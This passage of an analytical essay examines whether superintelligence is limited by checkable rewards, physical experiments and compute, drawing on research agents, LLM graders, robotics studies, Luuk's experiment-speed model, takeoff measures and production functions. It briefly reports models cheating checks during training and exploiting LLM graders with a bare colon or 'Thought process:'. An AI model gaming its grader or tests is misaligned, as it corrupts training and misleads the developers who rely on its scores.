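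This is a problem for training as well as for measurement. If a cheating attempt passes the check, training reinforces it as it would an honest solution. Developers also can't rely on a single fix, because a more capable model may find holes that the last one missed. Lean is harder to exploit than most tests because its kernel is small and people have written independent versions of it, but a test of whether a large program does what a customer wanted has no such kernel.

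### Research without an answer key

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on work that has no automatic check. They took the central question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave it to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, access to the open web, $3,000 of Claude usage and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote each submission then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would.

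The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers failed, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions close to those of the human researchers, then dismissed them after trying them on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets. In both projects, the agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of the $3,000 budget. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same faults appeared.

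As instructed, the agents sent drafts to AI reviewers, which noticed many of the faults that the human experts later found. But the agents lacked the ability to act on this feedback, and mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings and carrying on.

A reviewer that spots real faults may still not supply a useful reward for training. One agent reviewed its own paper through dozens of revisions and never accepted it. With a pass-or-fail reward, every A_i would be zero in that case. Developers would need a reviewer that can reliably tell a bad paper from a slightly less bad one, which is a finer judgement than spotting faults.

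Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and had themselves already answered the questions in their own way. The experiment also predates the autumn's proofs and used weaker models. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat it with newer ones, and until they do, nobody can say how much of the gap remains. They also list several narrower experiments in which agents beat human experts at AI research tasks with an automatic score, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. AI research thus includes both work that can be scored automatically and work that can't, and it is unclear how much progress AI can make through the first kind alone.

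### The data bottleneck

Where no automatic check exists, developers have to pay people to create training material. Transformer's article on the data bottleneck reports an argument that this will slow the move from automated AI research to superintelligence.

Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the think tank GovAI, argues that even AI research consists of many skills that people learn through experience, such as designing experiments or running enormous computing clusters. Much of this knowledge has never been written down, and some depends on studies that nobody has run. He thinks that even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, developers would need months of recordings to begin, their first attempt would fail, and learning to use the new kind of data would take longer still. Delays like these could add several years to takeoff.

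Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, already sees a similar shortage. To train models to resist malicious instructions, his company needs experts at attacking models, and there are few to hire. He says that anyone who tries to go too fast will "just produce slop". AI can't easily make up for the shortage, because creating realistic practice tasks for a messy workplace requires already understanding that workplace.

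Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, expects a better learning algorithm to make most of this data unnecessary. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, far less than Waymo's self-driving cars needed, so it is possible to learn from little data. If an AI could quickly pick up law, computer games and drug discovery from digital practice, it would probably have learned how to learn, and a small amount of human data would be enough to confirm this. He also expects the market to supply the data that is needed, given how much AI companies already spend on outside data.

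The driving example is weaker than it looks. The teenager has already spent at least sixteen years learning to see and move, and she finds out at once when the car drifts out of its lane. Someone learning to run a company for decades doesn't get such immediate feedback. Davidson's argument is stronger for jobs with quick results, which include much of AI research.

Reed's argument is also too weak to support the joint argument. A delay of several years would be a friction, in the DeepMind survey's terms, not a barrier. Part of his complaint has nothing to do with checking, because even a perfect learner with a perfect test can't know the result of an experiment nobody has done.

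### Substitutes for an automatic check

One substitute is a model grader, a second AI that reads an answer and scores it. DeepSeek avoided this when it trained the reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* because it found that models learn to exploit such graders. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, by Yulai Zhao and colleagues (2025), shows that several graders often passed an "answer" that consisted only of a colon or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:".

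Better graders have done much more. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek trained one model to find faults in ordinary written proofs, then used its scores to train another model to write them. With a lot of computing time per problem, the resulting model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a very hard contest for university students. This is progress beyond automatic checks, because no program can check an ordinary proof the way Lean checks a formal one. But the training began with proofs that human experts had scored, and mathematicians rarely disagree for long about whether a proof is right.

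A rubric, or written scoring guide, makes grading easier by splitting a vague judgement into smaller ones. For a medical question, it might award points for asking how long the symptoms have lasted and deduct them for recommending a dangerous dose. Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI tested training with rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, their best method beat training on a grader's single overall rating by up to about 30% in relative terms. But HealthBench is also scored with rubrics, which favours a model that has learned to satisfy them. Writing a rubric also requires someone who knows what good work looks like, so the shortage of experts McIntyre describes applies here too.

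The third hope is that skills learned on checkable tasks will transfer to everything else. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 models and found that most of the models that had improved at mathematics had gained little elsewhere. When they trained one model only on mathematics, the gains from reinforcement learning carried over to other subjects fairly well, while training it to imitate worked solutions often damaged its other skills. The reinforcement learning result supports Davidson, but the tests in other subjects mostly had clear answers too.

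A year later the question was still open. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* suggests that the ability behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and code, so AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. It is hard to tell whether the ability extends to writing, because users can disagree about the quality of prose in a way they can't about whether a Lean proof compiles. In a roundup from late November, Mowshowitz quotes one experienced user who calls Google's Gemini Neon great at writing and another who finds it very hard to get good prose from any model.

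### A machine that is always right

A machine that answered every question correctly, including questions about strategy and research, would be a superintelligence even if nobody could check its answers. The plain definition concerns what a system can do, not what anyone can prove about it. So users' need for proof can only limit what people do with a superintelligence, not whether one can exist.

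That limit could be severe. Suppose the machine recommends a treatment, and a correct answer would gain G while a wrong one would lose L. A hospital that doesn't know the machine is always right should follow the advice only if it thinks the chance of a correct answer is above

L / (L + G)

If a mistake would do a thousand times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the hospital needs to be more than 99.9% sure that an answer is right before acting on it. If it can check some of the answers afterwards, it can use the statistical rule of thumb that n successes without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. To show a failure rate below 0.1%, the hospital would want about 3,000 correct answers in a row to similar questions. It might collect those within a year for short medical questions, but nobody can collect 3,000 outcomes of five-year plans.

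The Riemann proof comes close to this case. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said in late November that it was very likely correct but that no human understood it yet, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. Mathematicians can accept it anyway because Lean, which checked it, works differently from Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts Claude, which is fuzzy and statistical, with Lean, which is literal and strict. Without Lean, almost nobody would have reason to believe the proof's 17 million lines, even though they would be just as true.

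An answer that nobody can check can still be useful. For decades, mathematicians have learned a lot by proving what follows if the Riemann Hypothesis is true. A government could use the machine's advice in a similar way, by preferring plans that work well if the advice is right and do little harm if it is wrong.

Training is the harder problem. If nobody could check any answers of this kind, the machine must have learned to give them by transfer from other tasks. Its developers couldn't distinguish it from one that was merely persuasive, and they might well release the persuasive one instead. An AI company can more easily test the machine's advice on how to build better AI, because it can try the suggested recipe on a small model and measure the result. For suggestions that no small experiment can settle, the company would have to rely on its researchers' judgement, and their time could become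 the new limit.

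## Physical grounding as a requirement

An AI company can test a new training recipe on its own computers, but nobody can test a new drug without making some and giving it to something alive. This is one reason to think that superintelligence needs physical grounding, or contact with the physical world. People who argue for this requirement usually have one of three claims in mind:

- A system has to learn its concepts by perceiving the world and acting in it. If so, a system that has only read about the world can't become superintelligent.
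- New scientific knowledge needs experiments, and experiments take time. This mostly limits what a superintelligence can find out, though it could also delay the creation of one.
- Changing the world takes machines and factories. This limits what a superintelligence can do once it exists.

The joint argument depends on either the claim about concepts or a strong version of the claim about experiments, because a system can be superintelligent without having factories.

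### Learning concepts from the world

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist, is the best-known defender of the claim about concepts. He bases it partly on a calculation that he described to Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each eye has roughly a million nerve fibres, and each fibre carries about one byte per second, so the child has taken in

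16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

That is about as much data as all the text used to pre-train a large language model, which would take a person around 400,000 years to read. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

LeCun's alternative is a world model, which learns to predict what will happen next, including the results of the system's own actions. Predicting video pixel by pixel doesn't work, because most of the detail is unpredictable. If you balance a pen on your hand and let go, you know it will fall but not in which direction. His design, called JEPA, turns each scene into a compact description that leaves out such details, then predicts the next description. He founded a company, AMI Labs, to build these models, so he has a commercial interest in the argument.

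The calculation doesn't show how much of the data a child receives is necessary. A child born blind gets none of it through her eyes and still grows up with ordinary intelligence. But she does touch and move things, so her case doesn't contradict LeCun's view that a mind must learn the consequences of its actions. He also accepts that language models work well in mathematics and programming, where he thinks most of the reasoning is manipulating symbols. That is a large concession, because much of AI research consists of mathematics and programming.

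Genewein and colleagues credit the related "abstraction barrier", the idea that systems trained on human concepts can't form new ones, to their co-author Alexander Lerchner, but the paper they cite, his *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), is about consciousness. Lerchner argues that an agent acquires the concept of red by experiencing many red things, filtering out their differences and keeping what they share. A program that clusters images may group the red ones together, but he thinks it has no concept of red because it has never experienced red.

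Even if Lerchner is right, machines might still be able to make discoveries. Suppose a program sorts tumours into two groups that no doctor had noticed, and the groups respond to different drugs. The program may lack a concept in his sense, but doctors could still use its discovery.

To argue that a lack of physical grounding is a barrier, the DeepMind team imagines a model trained on as much text as today's models, but only on text containing what people knew before Newton. They think it very unlikely that this model could reason its way to general relativity. But *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, by Hendrik Luuk of Pfizer, argues that Archimedes could not have discovered relativity either, although he had eyes, hands and one of the best minds in history. He lacked algebraic notation, calculus and centuries of observations. The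 imagined model might fail for the same reason, in which case a body would not help it.

### What robots can do in unfamiliar places

LeCun's main evidence is that there are no domestic robots, no cars that can drive themselves everywhere and no machines that can match a house cat (The Next Web, *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*). If he is right that the cause is a lack of physical grounding, general-purpose models trained mostly on text, images and code should be bad at handling objects.

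*On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026), a study at Apple, tested general-purpose AI models that commanded robot arms directly and adjusted the arms' movements as each task unfolded. On RoboLab-120, a set of object-handling tests, one of these systems succeeded 85.6% of the time without any training for the tasks. The two best specialist robot models, which had learned from demonstrations, succeeded 49.2% and 42.9% of the time. With real robots, the general-purpose approach succeeded in 104 of 108 trials across twelve tasks. Letting the system keep a memory from one attempt to the next cut its failure rate on a separate set of two-armed tasks by more than three quarters.

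This result is hard to reconcile with LeCun's statement that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions. The arm may sometimes have succeeded by correcting mistakes rather than foreseeing them, but correcting a mistake still requires recognising it. The models had also learned from images, so the result is stronger evidence against the need for a body than against the need for perception.

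Specialist robots have improved too, though their success depends heavily on what is unfamiliar to them. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports that robots running the robotics company Figure's Helix 2.5 model completed 56% of whole tasks, such as making a bed, in 30 homes they had never entered. A similar model without prior training on recordings of human behaviour completed 9%. These are the company's own figures, and Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* adds that the robots had practised the same chores elsewhere. Sunday Robotics claims that its robot folds laundry in unfamiliar homes with a 99.1% success rate, but News Anyway's *Sunday Robotics Home Robot Folds Clothes in Unfamiliar Houses with 99.1% Success* (2026) notes that the robot is not yet reliable at vacuuming, fastening zips or making coffee.

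New tasks are harder for robots than new rooms. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a robot model that can combine existing skills to use kitchen appliances it has not encountered before. According to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup*, the model succeeded 5% of the time in an early experiment with an air fryer; after a researcher spent half an hour improving the instructions, the rate rose to 95%. The model still can't make toast from a single command, though it does better when someone talks it through the steps.

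Even small changes in conditions can make a robot fail. In *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), a robot picked up a carrot from a moving conveyor belt in 24 of 25 trials under familiar conditions, but in only 8 of 25 under unfamiliar ones, such as when the carrot lay near the edge of the robot's reach. Further training by reinforcement learning raised its successes under unfamiliar conditions from 8 to 17.

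*Robot Generalization Beyond Volume* (2026) explains such gaps by how much of the world the training data covers. If each contributor's data has probability q of including a particular situation, the chance that K independent contributors all miss it is (1 − q)^K. If q is 1%, 100 contributors have a 37% chance of missing the situation, while 500 have less than a 1% chance. More recordings from the same few people help less. Homes contain a huge number of individually rare situations, so even a robot with a good grasp of physics has a lot left to learn.

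None of these results tests the abstraction barrier, because a robot can pick up a carrot using only concepts that people already have. The Riemann proof might contain new concepts, but that is hard to judge without a complete, readable account of it. However, the robots show that an AI can acquire a useful understanding of objects largely from data that people have already collected, which makes it much less plausible that an AI needs a body.

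### A model of slow experiments

Genewein and colleagues call the claim about experiments the "embodied bottleneck" and give three reasons why checking an idea against reality takes time. Chemical reactions have their own speeds, heavy objects are slow to move, and some systems, such as living organisms and the weather, are too complex to simulate precisely for long. Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, makes a similar argument about cancer in a column in News India Times. He writes that intelligence may improve the success rate of experiments on living systems, but the systems still take years to respond.

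Luuk tries to put numbers on this. In his simulation, an agent looks for discoveries that will improve its abilities. There are 100 real hypotheses, and in most scenarios many useless ones as well. The value of a hypothesis can depend on what the agent has already discovered, and some hypotheses become testable only after it has confirmed others. The agent repeats four steps:

1. It lists the hypotheses that it can test now.
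2. With probability β, it picks the one that would help most. Otherwise it picks at random.
3. It spends a fixed time on the test, however intelligent it is.
4. If the hypothesis helps, the agent keeps it and may gain access to others. If not, the time is wasted.

The number β stands for intelligence. Luuk sets it at 0.1 for an ordinary agent and 0.9 for a superintelligent one. If a share r of the available hypotheses would help, an agent picks a helpful one with probability β + (1 − β)r. The superintelligent agent therefore finds the next one faster by a factor of

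M = (0.9 + 0.1r) / (0.1 + 0.9r)

If half the hypotheses would help, M is only 1.7, because random choices often work. If one in a hundred would help, M is 8.3. M cannot exceed 9, which is 0.9 divided by 0.1.

Luuk ran six scenarios 100 times each. In two of them, ten key tests also need somebody's approval, which makes those tests much slower. The times below are averages, in the model's own units:

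| Scenario | Time per test | Useless hypotheses per real one | Known at the start | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the dots | 1 | 0 | 70% | 22 | 12 | 1.8× |
| Disaster waiting to happen | 1 | 3 | 70% | 98 | 13 | 7.5× |
| Digital | 1 | 9 | 10% | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6× |
| Digital, with approvals | 1 (20 for key tests) | 9 | 10% | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8× |
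| Physical | 100 | 9 | 10% | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9× |
| Physical, with approvals | 100 (500 for key tests) | 9 | 10% | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5× |

The first two rows differ only in the useless hypotheses. Adding them raises the speedup from 1.8 to 7.5 because the ordinary agent wastes time on bad guesses, not because the superintelligent agent gets faster. Luuk concludes that believers in a fast takeoff face a dilemma, because superintelligence gives a large advantage only when the search is hard, and in the physical sciences a hard search also means slow tests. He accepts that the dilemma doesn't apply to software, because a program can search through many bad ideas quickly.

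He also argues that the uncertainty that makes intelligence useful limits what it can achieve. An agent at the model's ceiling, β = 1, always knows which untested hypothesis will help most. But an agent that knew this would have little left to investigate, so real agents, which still have things to investigate, must fall short of the ceiling. Even an agent at the ceiling would have to carry out the tests.

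### How much the model proves

The limit of 9 follows from the values Luuk chose for β. When he compares the superintelligent agent with one whose β is 0.009, the limit becomes 100 and the speedup in the physical scenario is 55. Nobody knows what β would be for a human scientist, so the model can't predict how large the advantage would be in practice.

A factor of 9 is still substantial. If each physical test takes a month, the ordinary agent needs more than seven years and the superintelligent one about ten months. In the model, experiments prevent a takeoff in days, at least where new physical science is needed, but they don't necessarily prevent one within a year.

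The result also depends on the assumption that intelligence can't shorten a test, which Luuk calls "the model's strongest structural commitment". He defends it by arguing that a new method of testing needs tests of its own, but he admits that better instruments could make later experiments much faster, and that the simulation leaves this out. The Wright brothers' wind tunnel is a good example, though Mukunda's column uses it to show the value of quick feedback. The brothers tried as many as 200 wing shapes in it, which was far quicker than building 200 aeroplanes.

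Each test in the model also settles only one hypothesis. If exactly one of 1,000 hypotheses is true, finding it by testing them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average, but ten are enough if each experiment can rule out half of the remaining hypotheses. Luuk argues that richer experiments would add little because his best agent already wastes almost no tests, but that agent succeeds by knowing the answers in advance. For a scientist who doesn't know them, designing better experiments may be the main benefit of intelligence.

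Running experiments in parallel helps less. A drug company can test a thousand compounds at once, but if each trial has to follow patients for five years, running a thousand at once still takes five years. Luuk makes this point himself, and adds that many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

The most ambitious reply is to replace experiments with simulation. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) argues that learned world models can turn expensive physical problems into digital ones. In Luuk's table, a perfect simulator would move a problem from the physical scenario to something like the digital one, where the superintelligent agent needs 10.5 units of time instead of 979. Some evidence suggests that a world model can learn from very little data. In *World Action Planner* (2026), a robot failed in all ten of its exploratory attempts. After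 researchers trained a world model on those attempts, the robot succeeded 70% of the time on one new task and 60% on another.

But those tasks involved ordinary objects, whose behaviour is already familiar. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) warns that many real settings have no accurate simulator and no easy way to start again after a failure. A learned simulator is also least reliable in the newest areas of science, because it has no data from them. Engineers understand the physics of wings, so simulation should help a great deal in designing them. It should help much less in predicting how an untested drug will act in the human body.

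Most experiments in AI research are programs, so AI research belongs mainly in the digital scenario. The main exception is experiments with chips and other hardware. Under the plain definition of superintelligence, slow physical experiments would therefore delay it but not prevent it. They could prevent it under the DeepMind survey's definition, which allows about a year per problem. For example, no system could prove within a year that a drug prevents a disease over five years. Whether superintelligence requires physical experiments thus depends partly on which problems the definition includes.

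### Factories and years of progress

Mukunda also makes the claim about machines and factories. Los Alamos, where the Manhattan Project's physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for only 4% of the project's cost of almost $2 billion, while the plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. Building a bomb therefore took more than intelligence, but the physicists would have been just as clever without the plants.

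Robots could eventually supply the labour, but there are not yet many of them. Market Business News reports that five million industrial robots were at work in 2025 and that factories install more than 600,000 a year. At that rate, the number would double in about eight years. A superintelligence could start sooner by directing human workers, as the physicists did.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, proposes measuring takeoff by these physical effects because AGI and superintelligence are both hard to define precisely. Her baseline is the average pace of progress over the past 20 years in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry and spacecraft. She supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in those fields, and measures takeoff by how many years of progress, at the baseline pace, the fields would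 then make in each calendar year.

Suppose batteries used to improve by 5% a year and now improve by 28% in one year. That is about five years of progress at the old rate, because 1.05⁵ is roughly 1.28. The measure is harder to apply to something new, such as a machine that assembles objects atom by atom, because there is no earlier rate to compare it with.

Cotra uses the measure to separate three views. On the fast view, AI spends months improving its own software until it is vastly superhuman, while physical technology changes little. The AI then produces centuries' worth of technology within months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, AI must also automate the physical side of its own production, including chipmaking. Progress is more gradual and its physical signs appear earlier, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. On the sceptical view, there is no takeoff, and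 AI makes research modestly faster or only keeps it from slowing down. Cotra suspects that many people who expect AGI soon but worry little about it hold the sceptical view.

If the ordinary agent in Luuk's physical scenario represents today's scientists, his superintelligent agent makes about nine years of progress each year. That is far below the fast view and well above the sceptical one. But a superintelligence could exist and still score low on Cotra's measure. For example, if governments kept it out of every laboratory and factory, batteries might improve no faster than before.

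### A mathematician without a laboratory

Imagine a machine that is far better than any person at mathematics and programming. It has read every published paper and can use every published dataset, but it can't order a measurement, control a robot or hire anyone to do an experiment.

A superintelligence that can't run physical experiments can still do pure mathematics without any handicap, and most AI research if it has enough computers. It can also make discoveries in the natural sciences, because old data contain patterns that nobody has noticed. Kepler found the laws of planetary motion largely in Tycho Brahe's observations. But if the data fit two theories equally well, the machine can't tell which is right. Luuk gives the example of the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 and detected only in 2012. The machine might have made the prediction sooner and designed a better detector,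 but it would still have had to wait for somebody to build one.

Whether the machine is a superintelligence doesn't depend on whether it has a laboratory. A physicist who loses access to hers is no less intelligent, and planning an experiment is a cognitive task even if somebody else carries it out. A lack of practical judgement could disqualify the machine, however. If it has never learned how often samples spoil or equipment breaks, because nobody wrote that down, its plans may be worse than a good human experimenter's. Detailed records from working laboratories might be enough to teach it, in which case it would need physical data but not its own laboratory.

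The ban on hiring people also matters more than the missing laboratory. If the machine could hire people, it could sell software and pay commercial laboratories to run its experiments. The laboratories would work at their usual speed, but if the machine chose its experiments well, it would need fewer for each discovery than human scientists do.

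## Compute as a requirement

AI research needs a great many chips but rarely a laboratory. AI companies use chips to train models, run experiments, and run finished models (inference). In most experiments, researchers train small models to see whether an idea works.

A compute shortage affects training, experiments and inference differently. A company that lacks the compute for a large enough training run can't build a superintelligence at all. If it lacks the compute for experiments, its researchers, human or artificial, can't test their ideas. If it lacks the compute for inference, it might have a superintelligence but be able to run only a single slow copy.

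*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and that experiments took the rest. How much compute goes to AI systems that do research is not public, but it is rising fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

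Intelligence doesn't need a data centre in principle, since a human brain runs on about 20 watts. The amount of compute superintelligence needs in practice depends on the methods available, and better methods keep reducing it.

### Effective compute

If a new method reaches the same ability with a third of the training compute, adopting it helps a company roughly as much as tripling its chips. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying physical compute by algorithmic efficiency. If reaching some level of ability takes 10²⁶ calculations today and efficiency triples every year, reaching it in four years will take about 1.2 × 10²⁴.

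Genewein and colleagues combine three trends to estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Each year, chips deliver 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, companies spend 2.5 times as much on them, and algorithms become three times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten.

The figure for algorithms is the least certain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), from the research group Epoch AI, put it at about 3 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of ability and difficulty, and its main method gives about 6 times a year. The highest estimate, 16 to 60 times a year, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the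 dangers of advanced AI. The ranges for the first two estimates below come from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

| Yearly gain | What the estimate measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | Fall in the pre-training compute needed for a given level of performance, 2012–2023 | 1.5× to 64× |
| 6× | Fall in the compute needed for a given ability across many benchmarks | 2× to 50× |
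| 16× to 60× | Fall in the smallest training run that matches an ability some model has already reached, 2023–2025 | 2× to 200×, around an overall guess of 20× |

Over four years, an efficiency gain of 3 times a year cuts the compute needed by a factor of 81, while a gain of 60 times a year cuts it by a factor of about 13 million.

MIRI's figure is high partly because it measures how quickly developers catch up with an existing model. They can use that model to produce training data for a smaller one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an earlier language model's performance with 3% of the training compute. Nobody can distil a superintelligence before one exists, so the catch-up rate is more useful for forecasting how soon competitors could copy the first one than when it will arrive. Epoch AI's post gives a guess of 10 times a year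 for all training, including the stages after pre-training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

Some of this progress may depend on buying more chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer with the LSTM, an older design for language models. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10¹⁵ calculations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend continues to 10²³, the advantage exceeds 20,000-fold. A company that switched to transformers once and then kept buying chips would therefore seem to make algorithmic progress every year, but much of that progress would stop if it stopped buying chips.

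Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which ability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A is larger than T, better algorithms add nothing until training compute increases.

The evidence for anything so extreme is weak. The experiments behind the comparison stop at 10¹⁸ calculations, so the figure for 10²³ is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. Researchers may also have chosen methods that work well at large scale because they expected more chips, and might have found different ones if chips had been scarce. Epoch AI adds that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. Similarly, METR later found that training compute did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

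### Ten times the researchers, the same computers

Economists use a formula called a production function to describe how the amounts of different inputs together determine the amount of output. Let L be human or artificial research labour, C the compute available for experiments, and R the amount of effective research. Suppose all three start at 1, and AI researchers then raise L to 10 while C stays the same.

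If each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, the formula is

R = min(L, C)

and R stays at 1. The extra researchers have nothing to run their experiments on.

The Cobb–Douglas form lets one input partly replace the other:

R = L^a × C^(1−a)

The number a is the weight of labour. If a is one half, a tenfold increase in labour raises R to √10, or about 3.2. Each further tenfold increase would multiply R by about 3.2 again, so R could grow without limit.

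Both are special cases of a more general formula:

R = [a × L^ρ + (1−a) × C^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher. The formula approaches the fixed-proportions form as σ approaches 0, and Cobb–Douglas as σ approaches 1. Inputs are called substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

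With equal weights and compute fixed at 1, the formula gives:

| σ | R with 10 times the labour | R with 1,000 times the labour | Highest possible R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.89 | 2.9 | 15 | About 270 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |

When the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute (σ) is below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits how fast research can go, but the limit can be so high that it hardly matters. Unlimited researchers would only double the pace at a σ of 0.5, but could in theory make it hundreds of times faster at 0.89. So even if labour and compute are complements, a shortage of compute won't necessarily stop progress.

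### One dataset, two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the behaviour of AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and the compute used for training. They then looked at how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to staff. When the relative price of compute falls tenfold, companies use about 380 times as much of it per employee if σ is 2.58, and no more than before if σ is zero.

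The first specification, which uses raw compute as the input, gives a σ of 2.58. As compute became much cheaper relative to wages, companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as happens when one input replaces another.

Their second specification counts experiments close to the size of the largest models:

E = x × (research compute / training compute)

x measures how far researchers can extrapolate from small tests. If tests at a thousandth of full size reliably predict the full-size result, x is 1,000. This time the estimate of σ was −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ near zero would make experiments and researchers almost perfect complements.

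The answers differ because a single calculation became cheaper, while a full-sized experiment became more expensive as the largest models grew quickly. Staff became cheaper relative to experiments, yet companies spent a shrinking share of their money on staff, as would be expected if the two are complements.

It's hard to know which answer to believe. Whitfill and Wu think the first has better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the result, and it did. The first answer also isn't very stable. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently, which put it just across the line from substitutes to complements.

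The second answer has a worse problem because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute and assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of full-sized experiments, so one of the two inputs they wanted to compare never changes. Using the wrong fraction would not matter by itself if the true fraction were constant, because the error would shift every observation equally. The estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 is another reason to doubt the assumption, though that estimate may separate research from training differently.

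### Later work on the same question

Whitfill and Wu both helped write *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their 2025 findings inconclusive. It suggests that companies give teams random amounts of staff and compute and measure the results. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

Such a survey could show whether the fixed-proportions formula is roughly right, because under that formula doubling the staff alone would achieve nothing. It could hardly distinguish the other possibilities. In the formula with equal weights, doubling the staff raises R to 1.33 if σ is 0.5, 1.41 if σ is 1 and 1.47 if σ is 2.58, and no manager can guess that precisely. The differences become large only with ten or a thousand times the staff, which no company has ever tried.

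*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists ways around a shortage of experimental compute. Automated researchers might extrapolate better from small experiments, reduce the compute each experiment uses, switch to methods that need less compute, or find improvements that need no experiments at all. Better extrapolation would have a large effect in Whitfill and Wu's second specification. If automated researchers could rely on tests at a thousandth of full size, while human researchers need a tenth, x would rise from 10 to 1,000, and the same chips would support 100 times as many useful experiments.

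Reducing the compute each experiment needs would help less. An algorithm that halves the compute for an experiment also halves the compute for training the next large model, and the company will probably use the saving to train a better one. A full-sized experiment then takes as many chips as before.

Extrapolating from small experiments is difficult because some ideas work only at large scale and others only at small scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Conversely, training GPT-2 to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time, but the idea became very important with much larger models. A superhuman researcher would need a theory of which results carry over, and might have to run several large experiments to develop one.

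Labour, too, is more than one input. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. More efficient AI does more work on the tasks it can already handle, while more capable AI also reduces the number of tasks that need a person. A company with plenty of chips and millions of AI researchers could therefore still be held up waiting for a few human researchers. The model leaves out compute for training and experiments, so it adds a possible bottleneck but doesn't measure how much the others limit progress.

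### How long the supply can keep growing

For now, the supply of compute is growing quickly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest training runs are growing about fivefold a year. If that continued, they would be around 3,000 times larger by 2030. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows by a factor of 3.3 each year.

Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending on compute is growing fourfold a year.

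Spending can't grow that fast for long. Anthropic is now spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year. If that quadrupled every year for four more years, it would reach about $10 trillion, roughly a third of current US GDP.

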